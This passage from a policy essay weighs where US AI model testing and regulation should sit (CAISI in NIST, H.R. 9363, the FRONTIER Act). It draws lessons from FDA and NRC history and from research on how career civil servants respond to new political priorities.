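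The drilling case is closest to AI on three of the four questions: the technology developed faster than the rules, the regulator needed information from operators, and the industry could pay engineers more than the regulator could. It supports taking oversight away from officials who have a strong reason to promote an industry. It also suggests budgeting separately for the new office's skills, because moving the office does not add any.

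### H.R. 9363 would keep the center in NIST

Because no statute creates CAISI, the commerce secretary could probably move it within the department by order, much as Salazar divided the drilling agency. Moving it to another department would be harder, because Congress gives each department its own money and duties.

One bill would settle the center's legal status without changing much else. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four colleagues introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 18, 2026. The House Science Committee's replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would keep the center in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers would still submit models by voluntary agreement. The director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or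 enforcement power and could choose whether to publish an evaluation.

The text would strengthen the center's position inside government. The director would join any White House process on AI policy that involved several agencies, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That might have mattered in the dispute over Anthropic's models. But the right to attend wouldn't oblige anyone else there to follow the director's advice.

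The center would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer supplied, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the related activity. These protections should make companies more willing to share information, but they could also leave a regulator unable to act on the most useful evidence the government had.

On relocation, the committee's text says only that the commerce secretary "may" study making the center a separate agency within Commerce or moving it to another part of the department. The study is optional, though Transformer described the bill as calling for one. It wouldn't cover a move to Energy, War or State, where some lawmakers have discussed putting the center.

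The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members added work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining models' behavior, and AI systems that carry out AI research. Obernolte withdrew amendments to raise the center's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and to lift a cap of 15 on specially hired experts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more money for the center but put off deciding how much.

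Obernolte argues that a statute would provide continuity. MeriTalk reported that he said at a January 2026 hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a brand-new agency. H.R. 9363 would provide continuity for five years after enactment, when its provisions would expire.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a more ambitious plan on June 4. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as a draft for comment before formal introduction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft itself, would require the commerce secretary to establish the center but doesn't place it in NIST.

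The center would also take on some regulatory work. It would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check whether developers followed the law and managed catastrophic risks adequately. It would read the auditors' reports and could refer problems to the attorney general, who could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day if they broke the transparency rules. Transformer noted that developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to adopt its recommendations.

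A weakness of the draft is that the section creating the center would expire after three years. Large developers would have the first year to publish their risk frameworks, leaving the center about two years to supervise them. A company that disliked the system might decide to wait for it to expire.

A second weakness is that the draft could keep governments from acting on evidence the center gives them. Its confidentiality clause, like the one in H.R. 9363, forbids governments to regulate a company using information shared under the center's duties, which include receiving audit results and referring cases for enforcement. A court might reconcile these provisions, but Congress would do better to fix the wording first.

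The draft would have blocked many state AI laws, and this did more immediate damage to its chances. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Transformer judged that the preemption provision had almost ended the draft's chances in this Congress. The sponsors then tried to advance parts of the draft separately.

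The largest of those parts is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. It drops the draft's plan for the center and gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this official would write the rules, license auditors and receive incident reports. The commerce secretary could temporarily restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

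*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill as introduced creates this under secretary in one line of its definitions. The bill authorizes no appropriations, grants no special hiring power and never mentions the testing center. Yet the under secretary would have 180 days to complete three sets of rules. The CFPB had a year to prepare, guaranteed funding and experienced examiners, and still took two years to bring a case. The new office would have to borrow staff, most obviously from the testing center.

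By early December 2026, neither plan was law. A committee had unanimously approved H.R. 9363. The Great American AI Act was still a draft, and its sponsors were focusing on its individual parts. The FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19 but had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues relayed a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

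Lawmakers must reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump keeps his veto. Lawmakers also disagree about which department should oversee AI. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to develop enforceable safety standards. A House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would instead let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

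### NIST or somewhere else

The best argument for NIST is that its testing center has a strong technical reputation and companies will talk to the staff. Developers risk less by showing an unreleased model to a measurement institute than to an office that can fine them. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, wants the center to concentrate on standards, which he considers NIST's strength.

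Industry trust is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may support a testing center either for its excellent tests or because the center can't act on the results. NIST's technical reputation also depends partly on a small number of people, and housing the center there won't make up for losing them. According to the LessWrong essay, Chris Fall, the center's director, and Paul Christiano had both recently left.

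One argument against choosing NIST is that its staff have spent their careers persuading companies to adopt standards, and few have had to build a legal case against a company that refused. Another is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which says its mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Transformer noted that this mission could sometimes conflict with ensuring safety. The commerce secretary would be responsible both for promoting American AI abroad and for deciding what happens after a bad test result.

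Moving the center elsewhere within Commerce would address only the first objection. The center could work more closely with the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose investigators already enforce export law, but it would still answer to the same secretary. The move might also make developers more cautious about what they share.

A separate agency would avoid the conflict with Commerce's mission and could have a statute designed for AI. But it would need its own lawyers, personnel office and secure computers before it could test anything. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't stop a president from dismissing the agency's leaders over a policy disagreement. Separation would therefore protect the center better from a commerce secretary than from the White House, which already plans to bring three of the center's officials closer to it.

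Among the other departments, Energy has the strongest claim. It has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. Its weapons laboratories could help test whether a model gives dangerous nuclear advice. But the agreement makes the department a partner of the companies it would be testing, and Congress has had to separate nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion before.

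The War Department knows military uses of AI, and the NSA already has a central role in Executive Order 14409. Putting a testing center there would probably make classified work easier but publishing results harder. The department also buys AI, so it would sometimes be judging products it wanted to use. The State Department is well placed to negotiate testing agreements with other governments, but it would have to borrow most of the technical staff to run the tests.

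For now, the strongest case is for leaving the testers in NIST, giving them a statute, and placing the power to compel developers in a separate office. The center's most serious weakness is its lack of legal authority. Moving it wouldn't fix that and could drive away people who are hard to replace. The enforcement office would need its own technical staff and a right to see the test results, so the confidentiality clauses in both proposals would have to change. The case for moving the center would be stronger if Commerce kept suppressing its findings. Transformer reported that the administration stopped the center from publishing model assessments in June. If Commerce was responsible, rather than the White House, that would be a good reason to take the center out of the department.

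## Giving an existing regulator a different job

Whichever department gets an AI mandate, some of its staff will have to make a kind of judgment that is new to them. A tester at CAISI might now measure how much a model helps an amateur break into a computer network. If Congress asked her to decide whether its developer may release that model, she could keep her laboratory and most of her methods, but nearly everything else about her job would have to change.

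She would have to decide whether a model should be released. A score on a hacking test shows what the model can do, but a release decision also needs a threshold and evidence about the safeguards and likely users. Her report form would need space for the decision and for reasons that could hold up in court. She would need a deadline, because a company loses money while it waits. If her managers promote people for inventing tests, they would have to start promoting people for sound decisions as well.

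Her mistakes would also have different consequences. She can correct a bad measurement in her next report, but approving a dangerous model could help a criminal empty bank accounts, and refusing a harmless one could keep a useful tool out of a hospital. Regulators tend to hear less about wrongful refusals and delays, because patients who would have gained from the product may never learn that it exists, whereas the victims of a bad approval can find out who approved it.

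The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to make this kind of change in the 1960s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to do so twice, in opposite directions.

### Judging whether drugs work

Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for better safety data.

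Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to show, with "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that a drug did what its label claimed. They also had to wait for the agency's approval, however long it took.

Political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), shows that the agency's medical officers were already considering effectiveness in the 1950s. They could hardly decide whether a risky drug was safe enough without asking what good it did. Carpenter also describes how influence inside the agency shifted from the inspectors who had built its court cases against bad products to physicians and others who could judge a clinical trial.

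Judging drugs already on sale was harder. Congress gave their makers a two-year grace period, after which the FDA had to evaluate every drug it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* puts the number at more than 3,400, and an even larger number of similar products had entered the market without approval. The agency had far too few doctors to do this. Its new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences for help, and the academy's research council began work in April 1966, according to an archive note from the National Academies.

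The review had six steps:

1. The FDA asked companies for evidence behind each claim on their labels. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* gives a total of more than 16,000 approved uses.
2. About 180 outside specialists, on 30 panels, rated each claim on a scale that ran from "effective" through "probably" and "possibly" effective to "ineffective".
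3. FDA staff reviewed the panels' reports and published initial findings.
4. A company with a doubtful rating had a limited time to produce better evidence.
5. If the evidence was still too weak, the FDA offered the company a chance to request a hearing, and then granted or denied the request.
6. The FDA withdrew approval, and the company could challenge the withdrawal in court.

The panels finished in about three years, but the FDA took much longer to turn their opinions into decisions. By 1984, it had found 2,225 products effective under the new test, and 167 were still pending. The other 1,051, nearly a third of the drugs it had previously allowed on the market, had failed.

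The delay arose partly because the panels and the courts wanted different evidence. Panel members could use published studies, company data and their own experience with patients. The statute required controlled trials, so the FDA's lawyers couldn't rely in court on the opinion of six distinguished professors alone. The FDA didn't publish detailed criteria for such trials until 1970.

Companies sued. Upjohn fought to keep selling Panalba, a drug combining two antibiotics that a panel had judged ineffective together, and lost in a federal appeals court in 1970. In 1973, the Supreme Court largely upheld the review in a group of four cases. It held that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company that had no well-controlled study to offer, which may have spared the agency hundreds of hearings. It also found that one of the companies, Hynson, had offered enough evidence to deserve a hearing.

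Others sued because the agency was too slow. The American Public Health Association won a ruling in 1972, and the judge set a timetable of about four years, which the agency missed. On May 27, 2026, the FDA issued one of its final decisions, on pills that combined estrogens and androgens, in a case with a 1976 docket number. Five proceedings remain open, and the drugs in them can stay on the market until the agency decides.

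That last rule probably explains a good deal of the delay. The maker of an old drug could keep selling it during the proceedings and gained from every extra month. The maker of a new drug couldn't sell it until the agency approved it, so it had a strong reason to send good evidence quickly. If Congress ever requires approval for AI models, it will have to choose one of these rules for models that people already use. The stricter rule may not work for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall files that thousands of people have copied.

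Critics think the 1962 law did more harm than good. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) sets out their case, which began with a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year before 1962 to about 16 a year afterward. But the fall began before the law passed, and a count of new drugs doesn't distinguish effective drugs from ineffective ones. Peltzman's point about the unseen harm of delay has held up better, and Congress later let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

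### Separating nuclear regulation from promotion

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and moved its regulatory staff into the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The staff's official goal was now safety alone, but they were mostly the same people reviewing the same kinds of applications from the same companies.

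On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to find out why. It concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety its primary attention. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still trying "to nurture a growing industry".

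The Kemeny Commission blamed the NRC's "organization, staff, and attitudes", but much of its evidence concerned ordinary procedures that pushed the staff toward approval:

- Staff could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and could then license each plant without solving it. They did this with an accident study that their own advisers had recommended for the reactor at Three Mile Island.
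- The full safety review came only after a company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on construction, when demanding a major change was most awkward.
- Reviewers concentrated on parts labeled "safety-related", and the utility made the first decision about which parts deserved the label. A relief valve central to the accident didn't have it.
- The main inspector for the damaged reactor had finished an inspection shortly before the accident by reading records and interviewing staff. He hadn't physically examined any equipment.

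In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio switched off emergency cooling water during an incident. An NRC inspector tried for about five months to get his office to take this seriously, then went directly to two commissioners, who agreed that the issue deserved more attention. A week later, the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the same kind of cooling system.

The 1974 law changed the agency's name and purpose without changing reviewers' daily work, though it would be unfair to expect an agency to replace all its habits in four years. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study operating experience and expanded its program of stationing inspectors at plants. Those reforms gave some of the staff a job other than issuing licenses.

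### Executive Order 14300

By 2025, the main political complaint about the NRC was that it was too cautious. On May 23 of that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were eventually completed, but only two of the reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

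The order changes most parts of a reviewer's job:

- **The question:** The NRC must consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security as well as safety, health and the environment.
- **The evidence:** For a design that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested, staff should examine only the new risks of commercial use. The NRC must also reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk.
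- **The paperwork:** Companies should be able to submit standardized applications for small reactors that they plan to build in large numbers.
- **The deadlines:** Staff have at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing reactor can keep operating. If they take too long, a cap on the hourly fees the agency can recover will cost it money.
- **The cost of error:** The order argues that other energy sources also harm people, for example through pollution, so blocking a safe reactor has victims too.

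The order has a section on the NRC's culture but doesn't mention staff promotions. It does require a reorganization with staff cuts, which employees could easily take as guidance about their careers.

Part of this came from Congress, which had directed the NRC in 2024 to regulate without "unnecessarily" limiting nuclear energy. The order quotes that law and then makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission. A regulator can avoid unnecessary limits by dropping pointless requirements, but facilitating an industry is closer to the promotional job that Congress took away from nuclear regulators in 1974.

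### Rules and licenses by late 2026

The NRC had nine months, until February 23, 2026, to propose a complete revision of its regulations, and until November 23 to finish it. It missed the first deadline for its biggest proposals. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported another, on licensing and oversight, in September.

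The agency did finish several smaller pieces of the work:

- On October 22, it let applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy and War Departments had sponsored. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called this the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order.
- On November 3, it published faster procedures for contested hearings, which apply to cases announced from December 3. National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026) noted that the agency had dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers.
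- On November 17, it narrowed the work of its independent advisory committee on reactor safety. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that the change would take effect in February 2027 unless someone raised a significant objection.
- On November 23, the last day of the 18 months, it issued final guidance for designs that the Energy or War Department had already authorized, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported.

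Two other rules from 2026 began before the order. A new licensing route for advanced reactors became final in March, but Congress had asked for it in 2019. The order may still have influenced the text. Campbell (2026), in *What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings*, found that the final version dropped a requirement to keep public radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a standard the order criticizes. The NRC had proposed its April rule on environmental reviews in July 2024, and National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) describes it as separate from the order.

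Licensing moved faster than rulemaking. In September, the NRC approved construction of a small reactor at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River site after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule, according to *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The NRC (2026) later announced that a gas-cooled reactor was the year's third advanced design to receive a construction permit.

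These are good results for the order's supporters, but the new rules can't explain them, because the staff completed the Clinch River review before the agency had finalized any major reactor rule under the order. Pressure from leaders, the 2024 law and improvements already under way are more likely causes. The Tennessee Valley Authority also had an early site permit from 2019. It still needs a separate operating license, so the staff haven't yet reached the stage at which the Kemeny Commission thought reviewers were most reluctant to demand changes.

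The speedup also had exceptions. The NRC recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027. White House review, which a different executive order extended to independent agencies, also slowed some rules. Camacho (2026) reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but the rule went to White House review in July and was still there the following February.

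### More work for fewer people

The NRC had the equivalent of about 2,800 full-time employees at the start of 2025, according to Greenwald (2026), who runs a group that supports nuclear power. In May 2026, Bradley Crowell, one of the two Democratic commissioners, told the Senate that 510 employees had left in the previous 16 months, including senior executives and subject experts, and only 59 had joined (*Testimony of Bradley R. Crowell*, 2026). The departures equal almost a fifth of the original workforce.

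Not all of these departures resulted from the order, which came four months into Trump's first year. Camacho reported that about a third of the employees who left that year took government-wide buyouts, while the rest resigned or lost their jobs. The agency's top career manager was among those fired. Trump also dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Chris Hanson, in June 2025.

By November 2025, the administration was arguing that the NRC would have to grow to handle the new applications, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025). But Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) put the agency's next budget request at $892.3 million, about 8 percent less than the year before, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants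 to reuse DOE, DOD* reported a planned cut of nearly 200 full-time positions.

Supporters of the order say that excessive caution was the real obstacle to nuclear power. The chief executive of Constellation, the largest operator of American reactors, complained at the signing that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Companies developing new reactors also backed the rule on reusing test data. They can point out that slow reactor approvals don't make anyone safer if another gas plant is built instead.

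Some critics accept much of that. Crowell welcomed a more helpful attitude toward applicants and thought it had already made the staff more efficient. But he objected to the pace, and said the agency had refused requests to extend public comment periods by a few weeks. He also worried that moving staff to licensing would weaken oversight of operating plants. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists rejects the diagnosis. He told Camacho that cheap natural gas and a lack of financing had held nuclear power back, and that the overhaul would test whether regulation was ever the main problem.

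Another objection concerns the separation Congress made in 1974. A legal adviser from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear technology, sits on a committee that steers the NRC's reforms, according to Camacho. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that this adviser had spoken of the agency "rubber-stamping" designs that other departments had tested. Another person familiar with the meeting said Wright had mischaracterized a proposal for simultaneous reviews. Under the final rule, the NRC still makes the decision, and applicants must identify any difference between the test reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety.

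The permits show that inherited staff can work faster when their leaders insist on it. It is too early to tell whether the reviews are as careful as before, because a mistake in a construction permit may not surface until the plant is nearly finished. Early signs would be what reviewers demand before issuing operating licenses and how many inspections the agency carries out at existing plants.

### A drug-style regulator for AI

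The answers to the four questions for historical cases are more favorable for these two agencies than for an AI regulator:

| Question | FDA after 1962 | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Could it compel firms? | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing approval | Yes, because no plant can run without its license |
| Could it obtain information independently? | Partly, because companies ran the trials but outside panels judged the results | Yes in law, but its inspectors relied heavily on utilities' records in 1979 |
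| Could it hire the experts it needed? | Not enough of them, so it borrowed academics | Mostly, until the departures of 2025 |
| How fast did the technology change? | Slowly for any one drug, whose formula stays the same | Slowly for existing plants, faster for new designs |

Even so, people often propose an FDA for AI. Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define "approval regulation" as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and can't sell its product until the government has judged the results. They conclude that a simple copy of this system would be a poor fit for frontier AI.

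Their first difficulty is defining the product. A pill leaves the factory in its final form, but after a model is approved, its developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or change its instructions. Somebody would have to decide which of those changes require a new application. Responsibility is also spread among the company that trains a model, the companies that adapt it and the businesses that use it.

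The risks are different too. A drug trial can estimate how many patients in a thousand will have a bad reaction, but nobody can calculate a similar figure for a model that might help start an epidemic, because the outcome has no track record and depends on what other people do. Harm from a drug is also mostly confined to the patients who take it, while a single misuse of a model could hurt millions of people who never used it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore want governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods, which might make approval more workable later.

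The best reply is that better tests may never be developed unless somebody requires them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stresses that the FDA's control over the market makes companies produce information they would otherwise have little reason to collect. The agency's history supports this. Congress required well-controlled studies in 1962, and the FDA didn't define them until 1970. If Congress had waited for settled criteria, companies would have had eight more years to sell drugs based on doctors' impressions.

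But the FDA had an advantage in 1962 because scientists already knew how to run a controlled trial, and the agency's job was to make companies use one. AI testers can show that a model can do something dangerous by getting it to do it. If they fail, they can't be sure whether the model lacks the ability or they asked in the wrong way. So the reply is a good argument for compulsory testing and disclosure, but a weaker one for making every release wait until a regulator has declared the model safe.

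The FDA's older system may be a better template for a first AI statute. A developer would submit its test results and give the regulator access to the model, and could then release it after a fixed period unless the regulator objected for a stated reason. Companies would know how long they had to wait, and officials wouldn't have to certify that the model posed no danger. As in the NRC's new rule on test data, the developer would have to identify any safety-relevant difference between the version others had tested and the one it planned to release.

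Kelsey stopped thalidomide under that older system, but only because she could restart the 60-day review period when the company's data were inadequate. An AI regulator would need the same power, and enough staff to read each application before the deadline, because models would be approved by default if it fell behind.

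## How career staff respond to new priorities

A new statute or executive order can change a model tester's work within days, whether or not she agrees with the change. If she disagrees, she can do the new work anyway, turn it into something more familiar, put it off, argue against it, tell somebody outside the agency, or leave. Her manager can look for signs of each response, but most of these signs have other possible causes.

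| Response | What a manager might notice | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Work arrives on time, and staff warn early about problems | Fear of refusing, if the work arrives but the warnings don't |
| Reinterpretation | A report on AI security that closely resembles last year's report on AI safety | A vague instruction |
| Delay | Missed dates and repeated requests for clarification | Too much other work, or real doubt about the law |
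| Open objection | A critical memo or an argument in a meeting | A flaw in the plan |
| Disclosure to outsiders | A reporter or congressional committee has an internal document | A source in another office or at the company |
| Resignation | Experienced people leave soon after the change | Better pay, retirement or family reasons |

Disclosure ranges from lawful whistleblowing, such as reporting fraud to an inspector general, to leaking classified test results, which can be a crime. A manager who treats the two alike may punish an employee for a disclosure the law protects.

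In *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), political scientist Marissa Golden grouped career staff's responses to new priorities into four categories, with names mostly borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman. "Exit" means leaving the agency, and "voice" covers all resistance from inside it, including memos, foot-dragging, leaks and sabotage. "Loyalty" means carrying out a policy because the official agrees with it or thinks civil servants should obey elected leaders. "Neglect" means cooperating for neither reason, because the official doesn't care much or is afraid to refuse. A manager can easily miss neglect because the work gets done. A tester responding this way, for example, would run the assigned test but never mention that it measured the wrong thing.

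### A missed deadline

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a government testing center asks four people on March 2 to find out whether a newly released model can break into hospital networks. The report is due on April 1, but she has received nothing by then.

She looks at dates before motives. The team's emails show that on March 3 they asked the developer for the access they needed, and that they got it on March 20. Their calendars show that two of them spent most of March on another report, which her own boss had marked urgent, so this looks like overload so far.

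The team also says that the test might not be legal, because the center's agreement with the developer covers only unreleased models. This would be a convenient excuse, but it is easy to check because it refers to a particular document, so she asks the agency's lawyer for a written answer within two days. The doubt was reasonable, because the team had read the original agreement correctly, but the lawyer replies that they missed an amendment that covers released models too.

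She postpones the other report and sets a new deadline of April 20. Three of the four finish their parts on time. The fourth has the access, the time and the lawyer's answer, and he always meets deadlines on projects he likes. But he has just asked for the third time what "hospital network" means, which is good evidence of resistance, though only by him.

When she asks him about it, he says the simulated network is so simple that any result would mislead the department's secretary. He should have told her in March. But he may be right about the network, and she needs to find out before she sends the report or disciplines him.

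### How often staff resist

Golden studied Ronald Reagan's presidency because she expected career staff to resist it. Reagan wanted to cut regulation, reduced many agencies' budgets, and appointed committed conservatives to run them. She interviewed 70 current and former career officials, mostly in 1990 and 1991. About three-quarters of them were from the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career rank. They had worked at the highway safety agency, the food assistance agency, the Justice Department's civil rights division, or the Environmental Protection Agency.

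She found more compliance than resistance. Many officials said they had a duty to follow appointees chosen by an elected president. Fear also mattered, because some appointees kept "hit lists" and transferred or demoted people. How appointees managed an agency influenced its staff more than anything else she examined. Some appointees excluded career staff from decisions so thoroughly that the staff had little chance to object.

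Career staff were more likely to argue or leave if they shared a profession and political outlook with their colleagues, and if their agency had a successful past. At the highway safety agency, which employed engineers, lawyers and economists, the response was muted even when its head canceled a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags.

Golden's method can't measure the size of an effect, and people may misremember or flatter themselves when describing what they did years earlier. She reduced this risk by also interviewing outsiders and asking officials about their colleagues. Some officials were very frank, and one admitted lying to Congress under oath to protect his politically appointed boss. His case also shows that loyalty to a leader isn't always good for the public.

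Golden suggests that lawyers object more readily than scientists because arguing is part of their job, so staff in a small AI testing office might object even less than staff in the agencies she studied. Her work therefore gives the office's manager a reason to ask silent testers what they think. It is less useful for predicting resignations, since a good AI researcher today can probably find a better-paid job more easily than a food assistance official could in 1982.

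In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Wood and Waterman (1991) tracked the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years instead of asking officials about it. They found that all seven responded to political pressure, and that new appointees had more effect than changes to budgets or laws, signals from Congress, or reorganizations. They ranked these methods but gave no single effect size for all seven agencies.

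The ranking supports the view that choosing the right agency head matters most. But a count of output can't show whether staff agreed with the new policy or did the work well. The method also works only for agencies that do the same thing many times a year, such as inspecting factories. A testing center that finishes a dozen very different evaluations a year would produce too little data.

Staff can also resist while the agency as a whole complies. *Wood*, a summary on adambrown.info of an earlier study by the same B. Dan Wood, describes monthly records of clean-air monitoring and enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency from 1977 to 1985. Reagan's measures reduced regulation for a while, but Wood also found clear signs of the agency pushing back. A leader who looked only at the first months after a change might miss this pushback.

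### Who leaves, and who stops trying

Political appointees hold only about 0.24 percent of federal positions, so a new president inherits nearly all other employees. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) examines whether those employees leave. It uses records of about 3.5 million employees outside the Defense Department from 1988 to 2011, and controls for age, occupation, local unemployment and other influences.

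Most staff barely reacted to a new president. But the yearly departure rate among career members of the Senior Executive Service rose from about 7.7 percent to 9.3 percent in a president's first year, or roughly 110 extra departures among 7,000 people. Officials just below them became slightly less likely to leave, perhaps because they hoped for the vacant jobs.

Political factors had a larger effect on departures when several coincided. In a non-transition period, senior officials at a high-priority agency whose mission suited the president had an estimated 20 percent chance of leaving within three years. The estimate was nearly 26 percent when the period included a president's first year, the agency's traditional mission conflicted with the president's views, and the president rarely mentioned the agency's subject. The conflict over mission affected departures mostly in a president's first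 three years.

These figures can help a department plan for vacancies, but they are a poor guide to a particular office. At the overall federal departure rate of 6.2 percent a year, a team of 20 would lose about one person annually. The personnel records don't include the reason that person left, and they count the loss of a brilliant evaluator the same as the loss of a mediocre one. They also end more than a decade before AI companies began competing heavily for the people a testing center needs.

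An unhappy employee may also stay but work less hard. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, found evidence of this among more than 15,000 federal procurement officers, who choose contractors and monitor their work. They matched personnel files with voter registrations and compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party and the other party.

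Cost overruns rose by about 1 percent of a contract's initial value, or $100,000 on a $10 million contract, when the contracting officer's party did not hold the White House. This was about 6 percent of the average overrun. The increase occurred mainly in large, complicated contracts, where an officer's effort probably matters most. Complicated contracts were also more likely to finish late. Officers' workloads and types of contract didn't change enough to explain these results, and surveys suggested that federal employees work harder and identify more with their agency when their own party is in power.

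This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between Democratic and Republican officers, because each officer serves as his or her own comparison. But party registration is a poor guide to views on AI testing. A Republican and a Democrat might both want to test models for help with biological weapons, and two Democrats might disagree. Poor work on a contract can also show up in its price or delivery date, whereas a lazy evaluation may look much like a careful one until somebody repeats it. The study makes it plausible that disagreement reduces testers' effort, but it is not grounds for expecting a loss of 1 percent or 6 percent.

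*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) describes how Environmental Protection Agency staff responded differently to Trump's policies during his first term. Some refused to take part in them and left, while others reportedly stayed so that political leaders would still have the facts. A resignation may therefore remove the person who would have warned a leader about a mistake.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

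In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reported that administration officials said dropping "safety" from the name reflected a shift toward innovation and standards. Under Biden, the institute was meant to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust. The new center was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research. It would also look for security problems in foreign AI and oppose foreign rules that it considered burdensome to American companies.

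Much of the center's daily work continued. It stayed in NIST and kept testing models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements with developers. Representative Obernolte said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents.

Some staff stayed after the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, according to Transformer, though he had left by the autumn. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, after the change of president but four months before the change of name, so the new name can't have caused her departure. Several people have held her post since. It is unclear how many other staff left because of the conversion.

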